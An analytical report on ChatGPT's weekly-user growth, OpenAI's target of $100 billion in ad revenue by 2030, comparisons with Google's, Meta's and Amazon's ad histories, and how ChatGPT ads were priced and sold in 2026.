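OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It took about a year to reach 100 million weekly users and had 200 million by August 2024, according to Moon (2026), of the Korean news site inews24. The later figures in the table are OpenAI's, as reported by The Next Web (*OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*), Digital Watch (*ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*), Search Engine Land, CTV News and Radar Digital (*OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). OpenAI announces round numbers, so the monthly gains are approximate.

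| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly gain since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | 8 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 11 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 33 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 50 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 25 million |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |

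OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It reached a billion seven months late. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* dates the slowdown to the autumn of 2025, after a backlash against the GPT-5 model, while Moon blames competition from Google and Anthropic. The backlash and the competition probably both contributed.

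The jump to 1.2 billion is harder to explain. On September 8, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) still gave the number of weekly users as "more than one billion", and three weeks later OpenAI announced 1.2 billion. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, between the July and September announcements, which may have attracted users. But "more than one billion" could also describe 1.1 billion, so some of the increase may have come before September 8.

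The figure hasn't changed since. An OpenAI product manager repeated it on November 2, according to the research firm Sacra, and the company did so again in early December. Growth may not have slowed a second time, because a company that rounds to the nearest 100 million could add 30 million users a month for two months and still report the same number.

### What OpenAI counts

Axios described the 2.75 billion as users of OpenAI's products, not of ChatGPT alone. OpenAI's public figures don't make this distinction consistently. CTV News reported that the 1 billion users announced in July covered ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects to outside applications. A month later, OpenAI used the same figure, "more than 1 billion", for ChatGPT.

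The distinction hardly matters for now. ChatGPT Work and Codex together had a little over 35 million weekly users in September, according to Airefs, a company that sells marketing tools. That is 3 percent of 1.2 billion, and many of those people presumably use ChatGPT as well. The distinction could matter much more by 2030 if OpenAI sells hardware or popular new apps that carry no ads, because it could then reach 2.75 billion users without being able to show ads to all of them.

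A weekly user isn't always a separate person. Radar Digital points to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside academics. According to the footnote, OpenAI counts signed-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie. Someone who has two accounts, or who visits without signing in on both a phone and a laptop, can be counted twice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common this is, or whether the company still counts the same way.

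Counting some users twice doesn't change what OpenAI earns from ads, since advertisers pay for impressions and clicks. But if a tenth of the 2.75 billion were duplicates, OpenAI would have to earn an average of about $40 a year from each of 2.475 billion people, instead of $36, to reach $100 billion.

### The growth OpenAI needs

OpenAI's user base would need to grow about 26 percent a year to go from 1 billion at the end of August 2026 to 2.75 billion at the end of 2030. Starting from the 1.2 billion announced in September, it would need to grow about 22 percent a year. "By 2030" could also mean the start of that year, which would raise the 22 percent rate to 29 percent.

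None of these rates looks extreme compared with ChatGPT's past growth. Its weekly users grew by about 50 percent between October 2025 and September 2026, even with the slowdown. OpenAI needs another 1.55 billion users over 51 months, or about 30 million a month, and it averaged about 33 million a month over that last year. At the slower pace of February to July 2026, 20 million a month, it would reach about 2.2 billion by the end of 2030.

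An earlier OpenAI forecast used two billion weekly users. By November 2025 the company was projecting 2.6 billion for 2030, according to Profit's *OpenAI projects 220 million weekly paying ChatGPT users by 2030, report*, which summarizes an article in The Information. OpenAI missed its year-end goal the following month and then told investors it expected 2.75 billion.

### How many people are left to reach

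Growth of 22 percent a year gets harder to sustain as fewer people are left to sign up. About 6 billion people were online in 2025, roughly 1.1 billion of them in China. OpenAI does not operate there, or in Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. That leaves about 4.6 billion people, and OpenAI would need three in five of them to reach 2.75 billion weekly users. If the number of people online keeps growing at its recent pace, the share needed in 2030 would be closer to half, compared with the quarter or so that OpenAI has now.

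Only a few companies have had audiences of that size. The newsletter Cafetech in English compared the 2.75 billion with Facebook and Instagram. The table gives rough figures for those and other services. Most come from the companies, but the YouTube figure is an outside estimate and the Gemini figure comes from PYMNTS.

| Service | Users | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| All of Meta's apps | about 3.5 billion | Daily, 2025 |
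| Facebook | 3.07 billion | Monthly, December 2023 |
| Instagram | 3 billion | Monthly, September 2025 |
| YouTube | about 2.5 billion | Monthly, 2025 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly, September 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly, May 2025 |
| Gemini | 950 million | Monthly, mid-2026 |

OpenAI assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which is harder to reach than 2.75 billion monthly users. A person who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but, in most weeks, not as a weekly one.

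Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. It took another eight to reach about 2.74 billion, in September 2020. OpenAI assumes it will grow from a billion weekly users to 2.75 billion in less than four and a half years. It does have an easier starting point, because more than twice as many people are online now as when Facebook reached a billion users.

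Facebook also had no rival of similar size in most countries, whereas ChatGPT has Gemini. Airefs cites Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from 71.8 percent in September 2025 to 56.4 percent a year later, while Gemini's share had reached 25 percent. These figures leave out mobile apps. ChatGPT's audience could still have grown rapidly, since the whole market grew and people can use more than one chatbot.

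If people split their questions between ChatGPT and other chatbots, OpenAI will have fewer places to show ads, even if its weekly user count stays the same. Someone who starts taking half their questions to Gemini is still a weekly ChatGPT user, but OpenAI has half as many answers from that person to put ads under.

### What each user would have to bring in

Ad revenue of $100 billion from 2.75 billion people is about $36 per person a year. At a CPM of $25, OpenAI would have to show each user about 1,450 ads a year, or four a day. At a CPM of $60, the price it charged when the test began, it would have to show about 1.7 a day. If advertisers paid $4 a click, each user would have to click about nine ads a year.

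Not all of the 2.75 billion weekly users will see ads. In November 2025, OpenAI forecast that 8.5 percent of weekly users would pay for a subscription in 2030, which would leave about 2.5 billion who don't. Some of them will be under 18 or otherwise ineligible. In March 2026, about 85 percent of US users on the Free and Go tiers could see ads, and applying that share worldwide leaves about 2.1 billion. The last row of the table uses the 1.7 billion people implied by The Information's figures for revenue and revenue per user.

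| Who sees ads in 2030 | People | Revenue per person per year | Ads per day at a $25 CPM | Ads per day at a $60 CPM | Clicks per year at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 2.75 billion | $36 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 9 |
| Everyone except subscribers | 2.52 billion | $40 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Eligible users only | 2.14 billion | $47 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 12 |
| The Information's implied base | 1.7 billion | $60 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 15 |

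The second row excludes slightly too many people, because Go subscribers pay but still see ads. All four rows probably understate what is needed, because if OpenAI reached 2.75 billion weekly users only in December 2030, its average audience over the year would be nearer 2.5 billion.

At a $25 CPM, OpenAI would need to show each user about four ads a day, and each ad in ChatGPT has to appear under an answer. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending some 18 billion messages a week, or 3.7 per person per day, according to Chatterji and colleagues. At that level of use, even an ad under every answer would not be enough. At a $60 CPM, OpenAI would need an ad under nearly half of its answers. Many conversations are also off-limits to ads or unrelated to anything for sale.

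People may use ChatGPT more by 2030. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. If the average across all users rose by half, to 5.5 a day, four ads a day would still be a heavy load, with one under almost three in four answers. The average could also rise more slowly, because a fast-growing service always has many new users who haven't yet formed the habit.

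Nine clicks a year, or one every six weeks, seems more achievable. Each user would have to see about 2.5 ads a day if they clicked one in 100, or five a day if they clicked one in 200. Five a day is more than would be needed at a $25 CPM. An average of $4 per click worldwide is also optimistic, because $4 is the middle of OpenAI's suggested range for maximum bids, and winners usually pay less than their maximum.

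OpenAI could also reach $100 billion with fewer ads if each ad were worth much more, for example because ChatGPT became very good at predicting who was about to buy something. At a CPM of $100, one ad a day per weekly user would be enough. But advertisers would need to earn enough from those ads to justify paying well above OpenAI's launch price to reach billions of people across all kinds of countries.

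### Subscribers and advertisers want the same people

Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that about one in twelve weekly users paid by December 2026. That is already close to the 8.5 percent OpenAI had forecast for 2030. The number of subscribers has grown by roughly 70 percent since February, from about 59 million to 100 million. The February total adds 9 million business users, a figure Search Engine Land gave separately, to 50 million consumer subscribers, because the 100 million figure includes business plans.

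When users subscribe to Plus, OpenAI as a whole benefits, because a US subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, and would have to see an implausible number of ads to bring in as much. But subscribers leave the ad audience, which lowers the average ad revenue from each remaining user. The people most able to pay for ChatGPT tend to live in rich countries and have money to spend, and advertisers pay most to reach them.

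The cheaper Go plan avoids some of this conflict because OpenAI collects both subscription fees and ad revenue from the same person. OpenAI hasn't published how many of its 100 million subscribers are on Go.

### Splitting the increase in two

ChatGPT's ads reached a run rate of $2 billion in the autumn of 2026, so OpenAI needs 50 times as much to earn $100 billion. If its audience grows from August's 1 billion users to 2.75 billion, revenue per user would have to grow about 18-fold. Starting from September's 1.2 billion, the audience would grow about 2.3-fold and revenue per user would have to grow about 22-fold.

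On that second basis, users need to grow by 22 percent a year, and revenue per user, now about $1.67, needs to more than double every year. If the starting point is instead the holiday run rate of $3 billion, or $2.50 per user, OpenAI would need to multiply revenue per user by between 14 and 15.

The target for revenue per user is harder to reach than the target for the number of users. If OpenAI kept adding users at its slower pace and had 2.2 billion at the end of 2030, it could still reach $100 billion by earning $45 per user instead of $36. But if it had all 2.75 billion users and earned $5 from each, three times what it earns per user now, its revenue would be less than $14 billion.

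The changes in OpenAI's forecasts have been mostly in revenue per user, the less certain part. Between the forecast that used two billion weekly users and the one Axios reported, OpenAI raised the assumed number of users by 38 percent and the assumed revenue per user from $15 to nearly $60, though the $15 was for free users and OpenAI hasn't defined the later figure.

The starting figure of $1.67 is low partly because OpenAI had only just begun to sell ads in many countries. It offered them in more than 40 countries in August and 89 by late October, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI can raise revenue per user quickly at first by introducing ads in new countries, but it can do that only once in each country.

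### Meta's revenue per person

Meta is the obvious comparison, since it earns almost all its revenue from ads shown to billions of people who pay nothing. Mobile Dev Memo noted that Meta made $57.03 per person in 2025. The gap between that and OpenAI's $36 is smaller than it looks, because Meta divides its revenue by the number of people who use at least one of its apps on an average day, while OpenAI's figure is per weekly user.

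Meta doesn't publish a weekly user count, but it must lie between the daily and monthly counts. Those were 3.19 billion and 3.98 billion across its apps at the end of 2023, when Meta last published both. If the ratio of daily to monthly users was the same in 2025, Meta earned between $46 and $57 per weekly user that year. OpenAI would need to earn 64 to 80 percent as much from each of its weekly users.

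The comparison is less favorable to OpenAI per daily user. If fewer than 64 percent of its weekly users opened one of its products on a typical day, OpenAI would have to beat Meta's 2025 result of $57 per daily user to average $36 per weekly user. If half did, it would need about $73 per daily user. OpenAI doesn't regularly publish its number of daily users, but many people probably go a day or two without asking a chatbot anything, and fewer go that long without opening WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook.

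Meta's revenue per person also varies widely by region. The table shows revenue per user for the fourth quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published regional figures. Each figure is revenue from all of Meta's products divided by the number of people who used Facebook each month.

| Region | Meta's revenue per monthly Facebook user, October to December 2023 |
|---|---|
| US and Canada | $68.44 |
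| Europe | $23.14 |
| Asia-Pacific | $5.52 |
| Rest of the world | $4.50 |
| Worldwide | $13.12 |

The US and Canada had about 9 percent of Facebook's monthly users but brought in 46 percent of Meta's revenue. OpenAI's projected $36 per user a year is $9 a quarter, well below what Meta earned per user in Europe and well above what it earned per user in Asia. The Meta figures are from the holiday quarter, its best, so revenue per user would be lower in every region in a typical quarter.

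### Why new users bring in less

ChatGPT has been growing fastest in lower-income countries, where ads earn least. Since July 2023, relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, schooling and life expectancy, according to OpenAI's June 2026 data. By May 2025, growth in lower-income countries was more than four times the rate in high-income ones, according to Grounding Page's summary of a study by Chatterji and colleagues. Altman said in early 2026 that India had about 100 million weekly users, making it ChatGPT's second-largest market, CIOL reported.

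Most of the next 1.55 billion users will have to come from places such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, because rich countries have less room for growth. About a quarter of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with around 5 percent in middle-income countries. High growth rates don't by themselves show where most new users live, since they are partly a result of starting from almost nothing.

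Advertisers pay less to reach people in poorer countries because those people have less to spend. A shop that makes $50 on a sale can bid more for an ad than one that makes $3, even if the same share of clicks leads to a purchase. Fewer companies also bid in many of these markets, and people make more of their purchases in person, where online ads get no credit for the sale. At Meta's 2023 rates, 100 million additional users outside North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region would have brought in $450 million in one quarter. Fewer than 7 million additional users in the United States and Canada would have brought in the same amount.

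Where the new users live could affect whether OpenAI reaches $100 billion. If all 1.55 billion of them lived outside North America and Europe, and OpenAI earned about $20 a year from each, roughly Meta's rate in those regions in late 2023, they would bring in $31 billion. The 1.2 billion people who already use ChatGPT would have to bring in the other $69 billion, or about $57 each, and many of them live in poorer countries too.

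Incomes and online shopping will grow by 2030, and Meta has raised its own revenue per person considerably since 2023, so $20 may be too low. But Meta had spent well over a decade building up a base of advertisers in those markets, and OpenAI opened self-service ad sales in India only at the end of August 2026.

An answer takes about as much computing for a user in Lagos as for one in Los Angeles, even though ads sell for less in Lagos. Estimates for 2025 put the computing cost at $3 to $5 per free user a year. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's ads were bringing in $1.67 to $2.50 per weekly user worldwide, which did not yet cover that cost. New users in the poorest countries may therefore add to OpenAI's losses for some years, even as they bring it closer to 2.75 billion weekly users.

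## How Google's and Meta's advertising grew, compared with OpenAI's plan

Google and Meta each earn well over $100 billion a year from ads, but OpenAI plans to reach $100 billion much faster than they did. It plans to grow from $2.5 billion to $100 billion in four years, while roughly the same growth took Google 14 years and Meta 10.

### From $3 billion to $100 billion

The table starts each company in its first year with more than $2.5 billion in advertising revenue, since neither had a year of exactly that amount. Google's ads brought in $1.42 billion in 2003 and $3.14 billion in 2004, according to its *10-K* for 2005, the annual report that a listed US company files with regulators. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, reported advertising revenue of $1.87 billion for 2010 and $3.15 billion for 2011. The table's later figures come from Google's *Form 10-K* (2009) and Facebook's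 report for 2015.

| Years since the start | Google | Facebook | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.1 billion (2004) | $3.2 billion (2011) | $2.5 billion (2026) |
| 1 | $6.1 billion | $4.3 billion | $11 billion |
| 2 | $10.5 billion | $7.0 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $16.4 billion | $11.5 billion | $53 billion |
| 4 | $21.1 billion (2008) | $17.1 billion (2015) | $100 billion (2030) |

Google multiplied its ad revenue by 6.7 in four years, and Facebook by 5.4. OpenAI plans to multiply its own by 40 between 2026 and 2030. If it met its 2026 target and then grew at Google's pace, its ad revenue would be about $17 billion in 2030, or $13.5 billion at Facebook's pace.

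Google's fastest growth in the table was 93 percent, in 2005, when it started from $3 billion. OpenAI's slowest planned growth is 89 percent, in 2030, from a base of $53 billion. Large advertising businesses have grown much more slowly. Google's ad revenue rose from $79.4 billion in 2016 to $95.4 billion in 2017 and $116.3 billion in 2018, or 20 to 22 percent a year, according to its parent company, Alphabet. Meta's rose from $69.7 billion in 2019 to $84.2 billion in 2020, and then to $114.9 billion in 2021, a 37 percent increase that was the largest of the four.

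Adjusting for inflation changes the comparison only slightly. In 2025 dollars, based on US consumer prices, Google's $3.1 billion in 2004 would be about $5.4 billion, and Facebook's $3.2 billion in 2011 would be about $4.5 billion. Both companies reached the equivalent of $2.5 billion one year earlier than the table shows. They also passed the equivalent of $100 billion earlier, Google in 2016 and Meta in 2020. Growing from $2.5 billion to $100 billion thus took Google 13 years and Meta 10, the same as in the table for Meta. If inflation runs at 2.5 percent a year, OpenAI's target of $100 billion in 2030 would be worth about $88 billion in 2025 dollars.

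Amazon built its advertising business later, when Google and Facebook already dominated online ads. Its annual reports show $2.95 billion in "other" revenue in 2016, mostly from advertising, and $19.8 billion in advertising revenue in 2020. Google, Facebook and Amazon thus each grew from about $3 billion to between $17 billion and $21 billion in four years. According to Cafetech in English, eMarketer expects Amazon to pass $100 billion in 2028, 12 years after it had about $3 billion.

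The same newsletter says Google took 15 years to go from its first ads to $100 billion. Google dates its first advertising program to early 2000, so the correct figure is 18 years.

### Google: more clicks, on more websites

In early 2000 Google's sales staff began selling text ads beside search results, charging by the impression. Late that year the company opened AdWords, which let advertisers buy ads themselves, also by the impression. In early 2002 it began charging AdWords advertisers only for clicks. Google's total revenue, which included fees for licensing its search engine, rose fivefold that year, from $86 million to $440 million, and more than tripled in 2003.

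An advertiser who pays by the click can compare the cost of a visitor with what visitors spend, and buy more clicks as long as that spending covers the cost. Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* said businesses were spending more with Google every year because of the "greater and more measurable return on their investment."

OpenAI went from selling impressions to selling clicks in three months, compared with two years for Google, because it could copy a design that Google had helped to establish. That is a good reason to expect OpenAI to grow faster than Google did at first, but this advantage will be gone by 2030, so it isn't a reason to expect revenue to be nearly doubling that year.

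Google also sold ads on other companies' websites. Its AdSense program placed ads beside partner sites' search results and articles, and Google shared the revenue with the partners. These sites supplied $1.55 billion of Google's $3.14 billion in ad revenue in 2004, almost half. Google paid its partners $1.23 billion that year, so it kept about three-fifths of its ad revenue.

OpenAI's ads appear in ChatGPT itself, so Google's own sites are the closer comparison. Ad revenue from those sites grew faster than Google's total, from $1.59 billion in 2004 to $14.41 billion in 2008. The same ninefold growth would take OpenAI from $2.5 billion to about $23 billion. A network of partner sites could add to that, but OpenAI would have to share the revenue, which would make it hard to keep the 80 to 85 percent margin it forecast for free users.

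For most of this time Google grew by selling more clicks, not by charging more for each one. It attributed its growth in 2004 and 2005 mainly to the number of clicks and ads displayed, which rose as it added traffic, partner sites and advertisers. Paid clicks then increased by about 43 percent in 2007 and 18 percent in 2008. Ten years later, prices were falling quickly. On Google's own properties in 2018, paid clicks rose 62 percent while the average price per click fell 25 percent. (Google counts views of some YouTube ads as clicks, and these earn less than search ads.)

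ChatGPT's ad prices also fell sharply in the spring of 2026. Google's history suggests that an advertising business can keep growing while prices fall if the number of ads people click rises much faster. This would be harder for OpenAI, which would already need to show each weekly user four ads a day in 2030 at a CPM of $25.

Google also took years to earn much abroad. The US supplied 71 percent of its revenue in 2003 and 49 percent in 2008. In 2005 more than half of its traffic came from outside the US, but only 39 percent of its revenue did. OpenAI opened ad sales in 89 countries within nine months of its first ad, much sooner than Google could have, but it still has to find advertisers in each of them.

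### Facebook: fewer ads at higher prices

Facebook's ad revenue began growing more slowly just after it reached the level where OpenAI's plan begins. It rose 69 percent in 2011 but only 36 percent in 2012. People were moving from computers to phones, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had started 2012 with "no ads in our apps at all" (Broadcasting & Cable, *Zuckerberg*). After Facebook went public that year, its share price fell from $38 to under $20.

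Facebook responded by putting ads in the mobile version of News Feed, the stream of posts that people scroll through. Phones supplied 14 percent of Facebook's ad revenue in the third quarter of 2012 and 23 percent in the fourth, according to Facebook (2013). That share rose to 45 percent in 2013 and 77 percent in 2015. Mobile ads accounted for nearly all of the growth in ad revenue between those two years, rising from about $3.1 billion to $13.2 billion while revenue from all other ads stayed a little under $4 billion.

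In 2012 the company also launched better tools for targeting ads. Custom Audiences let a shop find its existing customers on Facebook, for example by uploading their email addresses. Facebook Exchange let advertisers bid to reach people based on other websites they had visited. App install ads gave mobile app makers a direct way to pay for new users.

Facebook, unlike Google, then raised its prices while showing fewer ads. In 2014 the number of ads it delivered fell 40 percent and the average price per ad rose 173 percent. In 2015 the number fell another 38 percent and the price rose another 140 percent. Facebook had cut the number of ads outside the feed and made the remaining ones more prominent. A growing share of its ads also appeared in the feed, where they got more attention and sold for more.

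Facebook's growth through higher ad prices is the more attractive example for OpenAI, which has a limited number of answers to put ads under. But Facebook raised its prices partly by moving ads into the part of the page that people came to read. In ChatGPT that part is the answer, and OpenAI has promised to keep ads separate from it. OpenAI can still try to raise prices by making the ads below the answer larger or getting better at predicting who will buy.

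Meta's advertising revenue grew in 2025 because the company showed 12 percent more ads and charged 9 percent more for each, according to Meta (2026).

### Battelle's comparison

John Battelle, who wrote about Google's rise in *The Search*, compared the companies at similar ages in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026). He estimated that OpenAI would take in about $500 million in its first full year of selling ads, based on the $1 billion run rate it had announced two days earlier. In today's dollars, he put Google's first year with AdWords at $169 million and Facebook's first year after launching News Feed at $80 million. OpenAI's first year would therefore be about three times as large as Google's and six times Facebook's.

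OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users when it began selling ads, so its start, which Battelle called remarkable, isn't strong evidence that it is good at selling them. Facebook launched News Feed in 2006, the year it opened to the general public, and didn't earn much from ads in the feed until after 2012.

He then calculated that if OpenAI grew as fast as Google did in its first five years, it would earn about $33 billion in year five, $67 billion short of its $100 billion target. Google's published accounts show that its total revenue grew 71-fold between 2001 and 2005, or about 64-fold after inflation. Multiplying $500 million by 64 gives $32 billion, which is almost the same result.

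Battelle's method favors OpenAI because it starts from Google's 2001 revenue of only $86 million, and a business that starts from almost nothing can multiply its revenue many times over. Google's revenue in 2002 was $440 million, the closest of any year to OpenAI's starting figure of $500 million, and it grew 24-fold over the next four years. The same growth would take OpenAI to $12 billion in 2030, about a third of Battelle's result. Facebook's advertising revenue was $764 million in 2009, according to MarketingCharts, and nine times as much in 2013. At that rate, OpenAI would earn less than $5 billion in 2030.

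However, Battelle's figure for OpenAI's first year may be too low, because he wrote before its ads reached a run rate of $2 billion in the autumn and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. If first-year revenue came to $1 billion, his method would give $64 billion in year five. OpenAI would need to earn about $1.6 billion in its first year to reach $100 billion in year five by growing as Google did.

### Does OpenAI have to take money from Google and Meta?

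Battelle accepts that OpenAI might grow faster than Google did, but he argues that it would have to take a significant share of the market from Google and Meta. He writes that companies spent less than 5 percent of their marketing budgets on digital advertising in 2001 and about 6 percent in 2006. Google and Facebook grew as advertisers moved their money out of newspapers, magazines and television. Alphabet told investors in its 2018 report that the shift from offline to online had contributed to its growth from the start. More than 70 percent of ad spending is now digital, and Battelle concludes that the transition is over.

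Battelle's figures also give an upper limit on the size of the ad market. Google and Meta earned $491 billion from ads in 2025, and he puts their share of digital ad spending at more than half. Digital spending would then be less than $982 billion, and all ad spending less than about $1.4 trillion. Excluding the roughly $60 billion that Alphabet passed on to partners lowers the limit on all ad spending to about $1.2 trillion. These limits are approximate because Battelle doesn't say which countries or years his percentages cover.

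The table shows what share of 2030 ad spending $100 billion would be if spending grew from $1.2 trillion in 2025 at each of three assumed rates.

| Assumed growth per year | World ad spending in 2030 | OpenAI's share | OpenAI's share of the increase since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.39 trillion | 7.2% | 52% |
| 5% | $1.53 trillion | 6.5% | 30% |
| 7% | $1.68 trillion | 5.9% | 21% |

To make $100 billion from advertising in 2030, OpenAI would need around 6 or 7 percent of the world's ad spending, or more if today's market is smaller than $1.2 trillion. Meta's ad revenue in 2025 was about 16 percent of $1.2 trillion.

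OpenAI could reach $100 billion without Google's or Meta's ad revenue shrinking. If ad spending grew 5 percent a year, advertisers would spend about $330 billion more in 2030 than in 2025, and OpenAI would need 30 percent of the increase. But Google and Meta have also been capturing new spending. In 2025 Google's ad revenue rose by $30 billion and Meta's by $36 billion. The combined increase of $66 billion is more than OpenAI plans to add in any year through 2030, and more than the $60 billion that a $1.2 trillion market would gain from 5 percent growth.

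These results weaken Battelle's claim that the transition is over, because Google and Meta still grew by 15 percent. But they support his larger point about competition. Most of the money OpenAI hopes to earn would otherwise go to companies that he says have more data, capital and experience. He includes Amazon and Apple in this group, which receives 63 percent of digital ad spending.

Amazon is also the best evidence that a newcomer can succeed. By 2021 it was earning tens of billions of dollars a year from ads, even though Google and Facebook were already established and still growing. But Amazon had an advantage that OpenAI lacks, because it ran the store where the products were sold. It could show an ad to someone searching for a product and then record whether that person bought it.

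### What OpenAI has that Google and Facebook lacked

OpenAI already had a very large audience when it started selling ads. Facebook announced its billionth user in the autumn of 2012 and earned $4.28 billion from ads that year. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in August 2026, when its ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Facebook was earning more than four times as much from a similar number of people, even before adjusting for inflation. OpenAI may be able to close much of that gap quickly because it doesn't need to find new users first.

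Facebook's later history also suggests that $100 billion is possible with an audience of the size OpenAI expects. In 2020, when Facebook had about that many monthly users, its parent company earned $84.2 billion from ads, or about $105 billion in 2025 dollars, though some of that came from Instagram. But the company's ad revenue had grown only about 20-fold in the eight years since Facebook reached a billion users, whereas OpenAI plans a hundredfold increase from August's run rate in a little over four years.

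OpenAI also argues that people tell ChatGPT what they want. Knowing what people want has been very valuable to Google, whose search and related ads brought in $224.5 billion in 2025, three-quarters of its ad revenue. OpenAI's target is less than half of that $224.5 billion. But if people ask ChatGPT the questions they used to type into Google, and advertisers follow them, OpenAI will be taking Google's revenue, which would support Battelle's view that OpenAI must win share from the incumbents.

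Google's revenue from search and related ads rose 13 percent in 2025, even though ChatGPT's weekly users doubled between February and October. Paid clicks increased by 6 percent and the price per click by 7 percent. People may be using ChatGPT mostly for things that Google never earned much from, such as drafting emails or explaining homework. That would be good for Google, but it would also mean that ChatGPT's conversations are worth less to advertisers than searches are. However, ChatGPT had no ads in 2025, so advertisers couldn't have moved their budgets there.

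Some of OpenAI's revenue could come from outside advertising budgets. Consumer brands have long paid shops for shelf space, displays and discounts, and part of the money they now spend on Amazon's ads comes from those budgets. OpenAI could draw on similar budgets by taking a commission on sales, as Altman suggested in 2025. For example, a hotel might pay OpenAI for a booking with money it now spends on commissions to travel agents and booking sites. OpenAI hasn't said how much it expects from such sources.

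### How the incumbents are responding

Google has put ads beside AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search engine. It also offers AI Mode, a version of search in which people can ask follow-up questions as they would in a chatbot. Advertisers can reach people using these products through their existing Google accounts, whereas OpenAI has to persuade them to open new ones.

Google doesn't know whether AI answers will be as profitable as ordinary results. Alphabet warned investors in its report for 2025 that it "may monetize differently" with AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that this could affect its growth and margins. Google charges advertisers for clicks, and an AI answer can settle a question without the user clicking. Google's overall search revenue has kept rising so far, but Alphabet doesn't separately report what it earns from AI answers.

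Google has held back ads from its Gemini app, which fits Alphabet's statement that it generally focuses on users' experience with new products before making money from them. Alphabet can afford to wait because its operations generated $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, enough to cover its $91.4 billion of capital spending, while OpenAI depends on investors to pay for its computing. If OpenAI shows more ads to meet its targets, Google can offer people who dislike ads a free chatbot of similar quality without any.

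Meta has used its chatbot to improve the ads it already sells. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on its apps, starting that December in most countries. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might later see ads for boots on Instagram. Like OpenAI, Meta can use a chatbot to learn what people want, but it can then show them ads in a feed that has far more room for them. This also avoids the risk of annoying people mid-conversation. But the ad appears later, when the person may have lost interest or already bought the boots.

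Microsoft first put ads in a chatbot in 2023, three years before OpenAI did, and now sells them in Copilot. It has advertisers and technology from its Bing search engine, but a much smaller audience than ChatGPT's. OpenAI had to build an advertising business for its larger audience, and spent most of 2026 developing the sales and measurement tools that Microsoft, Google and Meta already had.

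## How ChatGPT ads were sold and measured, April to December 2026

At the start of April 2026, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT ads to several hundred companies, most of them large, and gave them no way to tell whether an ad had led to a sale. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI was selling them in 89 countries.

### From a fixed price to bidding

The CPM fell from $60 in the first weeks to as little as $25 for some advertisers by mid-April, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Now Offer CPC Bidding Between $3 And $5*, which relayed reporting by Digiday. An early version of OpenAI's ad-buying tool also let some advertisers bid $3 to $5 per click instead of paying for impressions. OpenAI had cut its minimum spend from $250,000 to $50,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

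On May 5 OpenAI began opening the tool, called Ads Manager, to US businesses of all sizes. A business can sign up, set a budget and a bid, upload an ad and follow its results without speaking to a salesperson. Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, told reporters that the company had also dropped the $50,000 minimum, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*.

| Month (2026) | What advertisers could bid on or buy | Reported price | Reported minimum spend |
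|---|---|---|---|
| February | Impressions | About $60 CPM | $200,000 to $250,000 |
| April | Impressions; clicks for some advertisers | $25 to $60 CPM; bids of $3 to $5 a click | $50,000 |
| May | Impressions or clicks | Depends on bids | None |
| June | Also conversions, for some advertisers | Depends on bids | None |

Charging by the click still earned OpenAI less per thousand impressions than the launch price. The Keyword reported an early click-through rate (the share of ads that people click) of 0.91 percent. At that rate, a thousand impressions produce about nine clicks, which would earn OpenAI $27 to $46 at $3 to $5 per click. Similarweb measured a lower rate of 0.68 percent, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window*. At that rate, a thousand impressions would earn $20 to $34.

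Advertisers can still buy ads through agencies such as WPP or ad technology companies such as Criteo, but OpenAI's system decides which ad appears. According to TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to All U.S. Businesses*, Awan said the system considers the conversation, the advertisers' bids, how much of its daily budget each advertiser has spent, and the profile and preferences of logged-in users.

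On June 5, OpenAI began letting advertisers aim their bids at conversions, starting with accounts that had already recorded at least one. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported in May that OpenAI had also promised to add payment per action, but advertisers running these campaigns still pay for clicks or impressions. By the end of August, most campaigns used bids for clicks or outcomes, according to OpenAI.

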